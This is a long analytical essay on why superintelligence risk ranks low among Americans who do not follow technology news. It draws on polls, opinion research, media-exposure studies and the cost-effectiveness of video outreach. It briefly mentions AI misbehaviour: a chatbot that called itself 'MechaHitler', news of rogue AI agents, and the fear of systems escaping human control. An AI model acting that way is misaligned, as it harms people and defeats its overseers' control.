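# How to Get People Who Do Not Follow Technology to Care About Superintelligence Risk

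## What low salience is and where the public stands

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but several of the largest AI companies are trying to. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of such a system. At the extreme, they warn of extinction, meaning that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. Existential risk is a broader term that also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them.

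Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, hold opposite views on the risk. So campaigners can't cite an expert consensus, as campaigners against smoking could.

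The American public sounds more decided than the experts about whether AI could threaten humanity. Large majorities tell pollsters that it could, yet almost nobody brings the subject up without a prompt. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a threat. Salience is how high they rank an issue against others, or whether it comes to mind unprompted. A person can be very concerned about an issue that has low salience for them. For example, most people will probably say yes if asked whether antibiotic-resistant bacteria worry them, but they will talk about the rent if asked what is on their mind.

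### How the question changes the answer

Polls find the most concern about AI risk when they ask about it directly. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported similar unease from the same week. In that survey, 64% thought AI was moving too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

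Some of the concern behind that 73% has little to do with superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Respondents count as concerned about human survival whether they picture a terrorist using a chatbot or a machine nobody can switch off.

In all of these questions, the pollster raises the subject, and respondents can say they worry about AI without worrying less about anything else. A checklist of issues is a slightly stricter test. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results of one given to 1,119 adults on October 8–12 by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Thirty-five percent named AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy,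 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

The 35% who marked AI did not have to choose it over other issues, so the figure is weak evidence that AI is a serious political force. The five shares add up to 337%, which means the average respondent marked more than three of the five issues. Rating questions also let respondents call many issues important. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote, almost exactly the AP-NORC figure.

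AI's share drops sharply when people have to choose one priority. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in contested districts to pick a single top priority for Congress from a long list. AI got 1%, while government corruption got 15%. The list included "artificial intelligence", so forgetfulness can't explain why so few people picked it over other issues.

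An open question makes respondents name an issue themselves instead of choosing from a list. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked which one issue people would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Two percent gave an answer that Pew filed under technology or AI, 27% named something economic, and another 27% gave no answer. On October 10–12, during the same days as the AP-NORC checklist, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country. Inflation led with 22%. AI did not have its own category, and "other" answers came to 2%, so at most 2% named AI unless the coders filed some AI answers under a heading like the economy.

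AI doesn't seem to rank at the top even when people can give more than one answer. In Ipsos' *Americans’ economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026), registered voters described the main factors in their vote. The published list ran from the economy and high prices at 54% down to health care and abortion at 15%, and did not include AI. When AP-NORC (2025) asked adults in December 2025 for five problems the government should work on, the most common answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finance and health care.

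Fewer people name any given issue in answer to an open question than select it from a checklist, but the drop is much larger for AI than for most issues. The share naming the economy falls by a factof about three (85% to 27%), and the share naming AI by a factor of about seventeen (35% to 2%). Those figures come from different pollsters three months apart, and the AI ratio is rough because the 2% is rounded. Still, the difference is too large for timing and rounding to explain. Very few of the people who select AI from a list would have named it unprompted, compared with a good part of those who select the economy.

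The effect of a list is clearer in Pew's survey, which asked half its sample the open question and the other half the same question with five issues to choose from, none of them AI. With the list, the economy rose from 27% to 47% and health care from 4% to 19%, while the share with no answer fell from 27% to 2%. So about a quarter of the public had no issue in mind but chose one when Pew offered a list.

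An older experiment suggests that the issue might have done well if it had been on Navigator's list. In 1987 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked people to choose from a list of four national problems that only about 2% of Americans had named in an open question. Respondents could also name something else, but 60% chose one of the four. Unlike Navigator's list, however, theirs left out the problems that people usually choose. A short list without strong rivals can make almost any issue look like a priority, so it helps to check which options were offered when an advocacy group publishes a poll.

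The political scientist John Zaller offered an explanation for this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mix of half-formed and sometimes contradictory considerations rather than finished opinions, and that they answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind first. When asked about AI and human survival, they recall a film, a headline, or a nephew's remark on the subject, but when asked about the country's problems, they think of their last grocery bill.

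Evidence from Pulse, a large tracking survey run by the research group Rethink Priorities, suggests that people care somewhat, but less than the 73% implies. Concluding from Zaller that the figure is an artifact and that people don't really care seems too strong to me.

*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 US adults, taken between February and April 2025, that asked how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society. Nineteen percent did not worry at all, 37% worried "only a little bit", and 29% worried a fair amount, which leaves roughly 15% who worried more.

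About half of the same people also rated statements from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. So in the same survey and the same months, people agreed on average that AI is dangerous, while a majority hardly worried about it. Some of the agreement may be politeness, since survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. But politeness can't explain all of it, because a statement in favor of speeding AI up averaged −0.3.

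Respondents also didn't divide into the camps that specialists do. A statement about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and people who agreed with it tended to agree about severe danger too. Even a version that put such everyday problems ahead of "speculative" ones averaged 1.0, and people who agreed with it tended to worry more about severe danger, though that combination makes little sense. Jamie E and Moss suspect that the answers reflect a broad tendency to be concerned about AI. That fits well with Zaller's picture, in which people have a real but loosely organized unease that they rarely think about until somebody asks. Pulse predates the alarms of 2026, and worry has probably risen since.

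Even the 2% in Pew's open question overstates the salience of superintelligence, because "Tech/AI" covers everything from job losses to phones in schools. Some of AI's political weight comes from local concerns about data centers. EconoTimes cited a Gallup survey in which 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote, and Quinnipiac found 72% opposed to a data center in their own community. People can oppose a data center because of its size or electricity use without having a view on extinction.

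Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. *How People Around the World View AI* (Pew, 2025) compared 25 countries on whether people were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and only 16% in South Korea. Because the survey question was about daily life, the results are weak evidence about concern over extinction and no evidence about salience. Still, a campaign in the United States starts from a level of unease that a campaign in South Korea would first have to create.

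### Why a quiet majority has little power

A legislator can ignore a majority that isn't paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of fights over corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules on hostile takeovers bored most voters, and the organized managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted. The managers had lobbyists, politicians and reporters deferred to their expertise, and they sat on the informal working groups that did much of the drafting. But executive pay angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to defy the managers.

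AI follows a similar pattern. The companies that build the systems know the most about them. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults support independent safety standards, but that support puts little pressure on a member of Congress who expects no one to vote on the issue. Congressional offices seem to expect this. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers to choose the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Ninety-three percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Six percent chose AI and data centers, with hardly any difference between the parties' staffs.

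The staffers were roughly right about voters. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). All other issues combined accounted for roughly three in ten.

Culpepper's theory predicts that organized business loses some of its advantage when voters are paying attention. That doesn't guarantee good policy, since attentive voters can also demand something useless. The takeover cases also differ from AI, where national security gives governments their own reasons to act quietly. But raising salience makes sense for someone who thinks AI companies currently have too much say over the rules.

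### Who is not paying attention

The low-interest public consists of people who rarely seek out news about technology or technology policy. Pollsters seldom sort respondents that way, so any description of this group has to rely on related measures, such as interest in politics. In Pew's July survey, four months before the midterms, 24% of adults had given the elections a lot of thought, and 41% had given them not much or none. Thirty-nine percent of registered voters did not know enough about their own representative to say whether they wanted that person reelected. Pew also groups Americans by political values, and it defines one group, the Tuned-Out Middle, largely by its lack of interest in politics.

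In earlier Pew surveys, the share of Americans who said they followed the news all or most of the time fell from 51% in 2016 to 38% in 2022. These measures only partly track interest in technology, since someone can skip the news and still know a lot about AI, or follow every Senate race and never read about AI.

The groups that hear less about AI are, to some extent, the groups that worry about it more. Pew's 25-country study found that people with more education and higher incomes were generally more likely to have heard a lot about AI, as were men in many countries. In the Pulse survey, women worried more than men, and people in poorer households worried more than people in richer ones. (The Pulse write-up contradicts itself on race, with white adults more worried in the summary and non-white adults more worried in the body.) These are averages from two different surveys, so they don't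 show that any particular inattentive person is worried, but they do count against the idea that inattentive people are simply relaxed about AI.

### Easy to persuade and hard to move

Zaller's book also contains a simple model of how opinions change, and it explains a good deal about the low-interest public. Before a message can change someone's mind, the person has to receive it, which means both coming across it and taking it in. Then the person has to accept it. The chance of a change is the product of the two:

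chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

People who follow a subject closely hear nearly everything said about it, but they also know enough to notice and reject messages that clash with their values or their side. People who pay little attention hear less, but they are more likely to accept what they do hear because they are less able to notice such conflicts. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this for a single warning about superintelligence.

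| Interest in the subject | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change | People moved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 90 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 150 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 60 |

The low-interest group is the easiest to persuade once people take the warning in. Six in ten of those who do accept it, compared with one in ten of the experts' regular readers. But 900 in every 1,000 people in the low-interest group never take it in, so this group changes its views the least. People in the middle change their views the most, because they hear enough for the message to reach them but know too little to argue against it.

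This applies to AI only to the extent that attentive people resist messages about it. In Zaller's account, attentive citizens reject messages largely because political leaders have shown them which side they are on, and leaders have only partly done this on AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the twelve issues listed. If attentive people have no strong reason to object, their chance of accepting a message might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. Their chance of changing their minds would then be 0.27, higher than any other group's. The low-interest figure of 0.6 is also uncertain, since people with no interest in a subject may be indifferent to the message.

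Most Americans already say that AI could threaten humanity, so a message that makes only that point can achieve little more. It is harder to convince people that the threat belongs among their main concerns, alongside prices and health care, and someone who agrees once, in passing, may well no longer think so by the time a pollster calls.

Typical message tests overstate how many low-interest people a warning would persuade, because researchers pay participants to read or watch it, so nearly all of them receive it. A warning that persuades 60% of low-interest people in a test would persuade only 6% in the example above, where their chance of receiving it is 0.1. Better wording can't close much of that gap, since even a message that convinced everyone who received it would persuade only 10%. If their chance of receiving the original message rose to 0.3, it would persuade 18%.

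## Reaching people who do not follow technology news

Most people have now heard of AI, including people who never read about technology. In the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about it, 47% had heard a little, and 14% had heard nothing. But people who have heard a little may know only about chatbots and fake photographs, and may never have come across the idea that a superintelligence might escape human control.

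In Zaller's model, that person has almost no chance of receiving the warning. Campaigners can raise that chance only by delivering the warning through things the person already does, mostly watching entertainment, scrolling on a phone and talking to people they know.

### Avoiding the news and meeting it by accident

The Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report* surveyed people in 48 markets, and 40% said they sometimes or often avoid the news on purpose, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was that the news puts them in a bad mood, so a warning about extinction is unlikely to win them back.

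Other people prefer to watch something else. The political scientist Markus Prior showed in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) that whether they see the news depends heavily on what else is available. When American television meant three networks that all showed news in the early evening, many people with no interest in politics watched it because they already had the television on. When cable gave them other programs at that hour, they watched those instead, and the gap in political knowledge between people who liked news and people who liked entertainment grew.

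Incidental exposure means coming across news while doing something else, and it can happen even when people choose what to watch. Baum (2002), in *Sex, Lies, and War*, argued that entertainment-led programs, or "soft news", bring news of foreign crises to people who ignore politics. Following a crisis normally takes effort, and an uninterested viewer gets little in return. A talk show that interviews the wife of a captured pilot removes that effort, because the viewer learns about the crisis while watching for entertainment. Baum (2003), in *Soft News Goes to War*, used this to explain why Americans paid more attention to foreign crises after the Cold War even though they said they cared less about foreign affairs.

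Baum compared people's media habits with how closely they followed particular crises, so his evidence can't rule out that soft-news viewers differ in other ways. In a 2003 article, Prior also found little sign that people who prefer soft news learn much from it. Baum and Prior may both be right, since people can pay attention to a crisis without knowing much about it.

Soft news can also convey a different message from the one a campaigner would want. According to *Soft News and Foreign Policy* (2007), it dwells on heroism, tragedy and the character of decision-makers, and gives less space to the substance of a policy debate. In *Circling the Wagons*, Baum found that consuming soft news was associated with more isolationism and more opposition to an active American policy in Bosnia, but only among the least politically attentive people. Traditional news showed no such link. Soft news about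 AI might similarly leave inattentive viewers with a general distrust of the industry and no opinion about what the government should do.

Superintelligence has no equivalent of the captured pilot, but other AI stories do center on a person. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are a rough guide, as the paper acknowledges, and they don't show whether the people searching usually ignore technology. Still, the pattern is what Baum's theory predicts.

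### Friends and opinion leaders

A warning can also reach someone secondhand. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed a panel of voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign. The campaign converted few people, though the researchers had expected radio and newspapers to change votes. Voters often mentioned conversations as an influence. Lazarsfeld proposed a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who follow the media less closely.

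Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tested the idea on 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, and published the results as *Personal Influence* (1955). They asked the women who had influenced them on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then tried to interview the people named. The opinion leaders were mostly ordinary acquaintances. People who went to one woman for advice about films might go to someone else about politics, and influence usually passed between people of similar social standing.

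That last finding makes it harder to rely on word of mouth to spread warnings about superintelligence, because the first people to hear them tend to know others like themselves. The Decatur study also found less evidence for the influence of conversation than its reputation suggests. On public affairs, more than half of the changes of opinion involved no personal contact that the women could remember.

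Figures from YouTube suggest that friends play a fairly small part in how people find videos there. 80,000 Hours (2025), a nonprofit best known for career advice, published data on two long videos it made about AI risk. The first dramatized *AI 2027*, a written scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, and had 8.9 million views. Only about 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, which includes links that people post in group chats. For the second, about a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", the share was 1.1%. Hank Green, a popular YouTuber, told followers to watch the second video twice. 80,000 Hours saw no noticeable rise in views, though his recommendation may have brought in subscribers.

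YouTube's own recommendations probably brought in most of the viewers, although traffic data miss word of mouth when someone hears about a video from a friend and then searches for it on YouTube. But unlike three networks showing the news at the same hour, a recommendation system selects people who are likely to click, and someone who has never clicked on anything about AI is unlikely to be among them.

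### What a few news stories can do

Editors cover subjects that people are already discussing, so it's hard to tell how much discussion the coverage causes. King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by randomizing when stories ran. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments.

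For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets then agreed on a subject within it, and each prepared an article. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and picked one at random for publication. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared what Twitter users posted in the two kinds of week.

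On the first day, posts about the broad policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts on average. That equals 62.7% of a normal day's volume, but the rise over the whole week was about 10%. The effect had faded to roughly nothing by the sixth day. The number of different people posting also rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from a few enthusiasts posting more. Opinion in the posts shifted by 2.3 percentage points toward the side the articles took.

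That is a lot of influence for about three small outlets, and it was similar for Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and every region. This should encourage campaigners who can't get into *The New York Times*. But everyone in the data was posting about public policy on Twitter, so they don't represent the low-interest public well. The extra posts may have appeared in the feeds of people who never post, but the researchers didn't measure that. They also chose quiet weeks. By their own comparison, a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much activity.

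Later experiments suggest that news changes people's knowledge more easily than their political views. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to run four experiments with about 15,000 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to true or false stories about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. The true stories had a large effect on factual knowledge but about zero effect on political attitudes and policy preferences.

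The experiments compared true news with false news. They didn't test whether reading about a subject makes it seem more important, because every participant saw a story. They do show that people can take in a fact without changing their politics. Someone might read how likely AI researchers think extinction is, remember it, and still want Congress to work on rent.

Placing a story where people already get their news also seems wiser than founding a new outlet, which would have trouble attracting an audience. In *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, people avoided news sources they didn't recognize, but when they saw coverage from one, it influenced them about as much as coverage from an established outlet.

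### Films and books

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war reaching Kansas, on November 20, 1983. William Adams and colleagues surveyed the public just before and just after the broadcast and found that opinion had barely changed, as they reported in *Before and After The Day After: The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama* (1986).

Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless count the film as a success, citing a 1989 study by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak of its effect on attitudes. The film may well have affected some viewers. But roughly half of American adults were watching, so a ten-point shift among viewers would have moved the national figures by about five points, enough for a survey to detect. Nuclear war already frightened people in 1983, so the film had little room to frighten them more, and today's AI warnings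 have a similar problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues add that nuclear war was easier to imagine, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. Viewers of a film about superintelligence have no such pictures or memories. *The Day After* may have mattered most because Ronald Reagan saw it. He watched it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", though it's hard to establish how much it affected his arms policy.

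*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which sudden climate change freezes New York, had a much smaller audience. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate, estimated that about one American adult in ten saw it in a theater. In his survey, 83% of people who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after he controlled for politics and demographics, but people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to buy a ticket. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point. Leiserowitz found no shift in national opinion.

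Thomas Lowe and colleagues accounted for who chooses to watch by questioning British filmgoers before and after screenings, so that everyone in the comparison had bought a ticket. After the film, people were more worried about climate change and more motivated to act. But they also thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than people had thought beforehand, and they had trouble telling the science from the fiction. A thriller about a rogue AI could easily have the same effect, making viewers more uneasy but also more inclined to see the danger as fiction.

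Books reach far fewer people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, but sales rankings don't measure how many buyers finished it or changed their minds. Even half a million American readers, a generous estimate, would be only about 0.2% of adults, and nearly all of them would have deliberately chosen a book with that title. If the book does reach people who don't follow technology news, it will be through interviews, reviews and conversations.

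The 80,000 Hours documentary videos offer better audience data than most films do. People watched the first, which is about half an hour long, for a total of 1.4 million hours, or nine or ten minutes per view. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched, and the second cost roughly 40 cents per hour watched. The makers guess that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading their website. They say the range is so wide because they lack good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behavior.

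### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare video makers in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their measure is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and they divide it by cost:

score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Qa is the quality of the audience, where a randomly chosen person counts as 1 and more influential viewers count for more. Qf is how well the video conveys its message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos. Qm is how closely the message matches what the scorer wants to say, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cost includes unpaid time at market rates and is net of advertising income. Where creators didn't supply data, Abramovitch and Chen generally assumed that viewers watched a third of each video.

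One commenter estimated the cost-effectiveness of *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence. Its 507,000 views amount to about 4.56 million viewer-minutes if people watched a third of the film on average. The commenter used the film's $20,000 prize as a stand-in for its cost, which gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. Weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would double that to 456. Weights of 2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are no less defensible, would cut the unweighted figure to 68.

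Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get around 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimate about 24 for a Super Bowl ad and 10 for paying people the average world wage to watch. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, two channels that earn money from their content, ranked highest. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million. Organizers have also begun to measure minutes per dollar. In *The Creator Fellowship*, a proposal to train new video makers, Mox promises about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar.

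The rankings depend heavily on the data and measures used. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, replied that the estimate had missed most of the minutes people spent watching them, and that the correct figure was 160 per dollar, not 18. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, re-ranked the channels using the original data. The table shows his figures for views per dollar and each channel's rank when both views and minutes are counted.

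| Channel | Views per dollar | Place when views and minutes both count |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 |

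Counting minutes favors depth over reach. A two-minute introduction watched by 100 million people earns 200 million viewer-minutes, while an hour of video watched by 4 million people earns 240 million and so scores slightly higher. Abramovitch defended this by asking when anyone had ever taken action because of a one-minute video. That's a fair question if the goal is to recruit researchers. But for a campaign aimed at the general public, the short introduction reaches 96 million more people, many of whom would never choose to watch for an hour.

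The audience weight is skewed in the same direction. Miles got a 12, partly because nearly all of the roughly 50 people whom Abramovitch asked about AI safety video makers named him first. Abramovitch had met most of them at social gatherings in San Francisco. Using the original estimates of 31.6 million viewer-minutes and $1 million in costs, and setting the other weights at 1, Miles scores about 380 weighted viewer-minutes per dollar with an audience weight of 12. If all viewers count equally, as voters do in an election, the score falls to about 32.

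A more basic objection is that watch time measures neither understanding nor action. Trazzi gave the example of a video by the channel Siliconversations, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A video on the much larger Rational Animations channel, made with the same campaign group, had far more views but produced fewer emails. So one video can have more watch time than another and still prompt less political action. Email counts are also an imperfect measure, since one person can send several and viewers may have been worried before watching.

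Advertisers pay for something like watch time, which is the best argument for using it as a measure. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, wrote that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video, presumably because long videos sell more products. But getting a fan to buy something is different from introducing a stranger to an idea. One of Trazzi's clips had 1.4 million views. About 15% of viewers watched to the end, and the clip gained 11,000 followers, under 1% of views. That is a poor rate for a sponsor, but some of those viewers may never have heard the argument before.

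Asking people directly is better than either. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people before and after they saw its material. Its founder reported that 22% lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and estimated that 1.8 million people had done so in total. The survey result is evidence of changed opinion, but the total is much less reliable because it relies mostly on circulation figures, which the founder admits may be too high, and most people who buy a newspaper skip most of it.

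### Sorting the public into segments

Audience segmentation divides a population into groups of people who answer survey questions similarly, so that a campaign can choose which groups to address. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) applied this method to AI, using a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland.

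Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents answered fifteen questions by moving a slider between two opposite statements. The analysts put all the answers on the same scale and ran a principal component analysis, which combines questions whose answers tend to vary together. If people who expect AI to take jobs also expect it to increase inequality, the two questions largely merge into one dimension. The first three dimensions captured 49% of the variation in the answers.

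The analysts then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the respondents as a cloud of points made up of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is a person's position on the dimensions, and p(x) is how common that position is. πₖ is the share of people in cluster k, μₖ is the cluster's center, and Σₖ is its spread. A computer adjusts these values until they fit the data as well as possible, then works out each person's probability of belonging to each cluster. To decide how many clusters to use, the analysts relied on the Bayesian Information Criterion:

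BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L measures how well the model fits, k is now the number of values the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower score is better, so an extra cluster is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity. This procedure gave 20 segments.

The segments are less distinct than a list of their names makes them seem. The analysts put each person in the most probable segment, so someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one and a 35% chance of belonging to another counts only as a member of the first. The number of segments also depends on the questions and the method. *The UK AI Compass* (2026), a survey of 2,911 British adults, found six mindsets.

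Seismic singled out five of its 20 segments: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. People in these segments were more worried about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs were more exposed to it, and were more likely to take civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues focus on the Urbanites and the Guardians, whom they call World Guardians. These two groups include about 51 million people, roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries.

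This is a sensible choice if the aim is to pressure lawmakers soon, since a small group who write letters will have more influence than a much larger group who are indifferent. But it almost inevitably leaves out the low-interest public. The Urbanites are well educated and follow current events closely, and the Guardians are highly engaged with the news. A worried person who avoids the news and has never signed a petition is unlikely to end up in either group. The survey also recorded how willing people said they were to act, which is weaker evidence than an experiment showing that a message persuaded them.

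The chosen segments could still reach others as opinion leaders. But in the Decatur study, influence passed mostly between people of similar standing, so a software manager in Chicago may alert only other software managers. The Guardians look more promising because they get their news from national and local television, where a story about AI can also reach viewers who tuned in for the weather. A segmentation designed for the low-interest public would group people first by what they watch and whom they talk to, then by how worried they are.

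## Why superintelligence is hard to picture, and what explanation changes

People who do hear the warning still have to imagine something nobody has seen. Some critics think this counts against the idea itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers one of them, Fearon, who asked how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. That objection is too broad, because a beginner can't conceive of the moves a chess grandmaster will play but can still be fairly sure of losing. Still, it's a lot to ask people with no interest in technology to fear an outcome when nobody can tell them how it would happen.

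### What people picture instead

Many people seem to picture something more familiar than superintelligence, such as a criminal or a hostile government with a powerful tool. That would explain why more people worried about humans misusing AI (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%) in the Quinnipiac University Poll from September 2026. The question forced a choice, so some of the 52% may fear agents too. The poll also followed news of rogue AI agents, which if anything should have raised the 33%.

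Misuse is a real danger, but people who picture it will probably want different things from the government than people who picture a loss of control. Keeping AI away from criminals does not stop a company from building a system it can't control.

The most detailed record of why people dismissed the extinction warning dates from 2023. That May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the written answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes. An answer could fall under more than one theme.

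The most common reason, at 36%, was that other priorities mattered more. Another 23.4% simply denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI wasn't a threat yet. 8.8% said people would stay in control, and the same share mentioned AI's benefits.

Part of that 36% comes from the wording of the statement. Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, but some of them still thought AI was dangerous. Others brought up climate change, which may be why younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% compared with 28%). Someone who thinks AI is less urgent than climate change can still support strict rules for AI companies.

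The people who said "not yet" were judging the AI of 2023. One complained that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation, and another had written a paper in 1984 on the dangers of AI and was still waiting for them to appear. Fewer people would probably give this answer today. Many of those who gave it also seemed to think nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction, but some disasters, such as a dam collapse, have to be prevented in advance.

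A campaigner who sets out to correct the public's misconceptions about AI is sometimes taking a side in a dispute among experts. Some objections look like plain misunderstandings. Several people said AI can only do what someone programs it to do, and one did not understand why nobody could just shut the computer off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that people can turn off AIs that misbehave, while another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans.

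It's also unclear how much correcting them would help. As Rethink Priorities acknowledged, people may not know why they disagree and may come up with a reason when surveyed. Someone who gives up the objection about Siri may find another.

### Psychological barriers and their replication record

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the extinction warning fails because of barriers that better explanation can't easily overcome. They rely mostly on older psychology research, and their own message test compared themes without isolating any of these barriers.

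Trippenbach and colleagues base their boldest claim on terror management theory. According to the theory, awareness of death causes so much anxiety that people defend themselves against reminders of it, partly by holding more tightly to their existing worldview. If the theory is right, a slogan like "everyone dies" would attract attention and then make people reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues even suggest that much of the population may be by nature unable to engage with the risk.

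The main evidence for the theory comes from experiments on "mortality salience", which means reminding people of their own death. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) repeated the experiment at 21 American labs with more than 2,200 participants. The effect did not appear in the half of the labs that used a procedure the original researchers had helped refine, or in the half that worked without expert advice.

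One of the original researchers had warned against running the study around the 2016 election, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might exist in some political climates. Critics also disputed which data belonged in the analysis. But other researchers tried many combinations of data and assumptions, and most of the results still went against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported more failed replications, as did *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad), whose larger experiment had 784 American participants.

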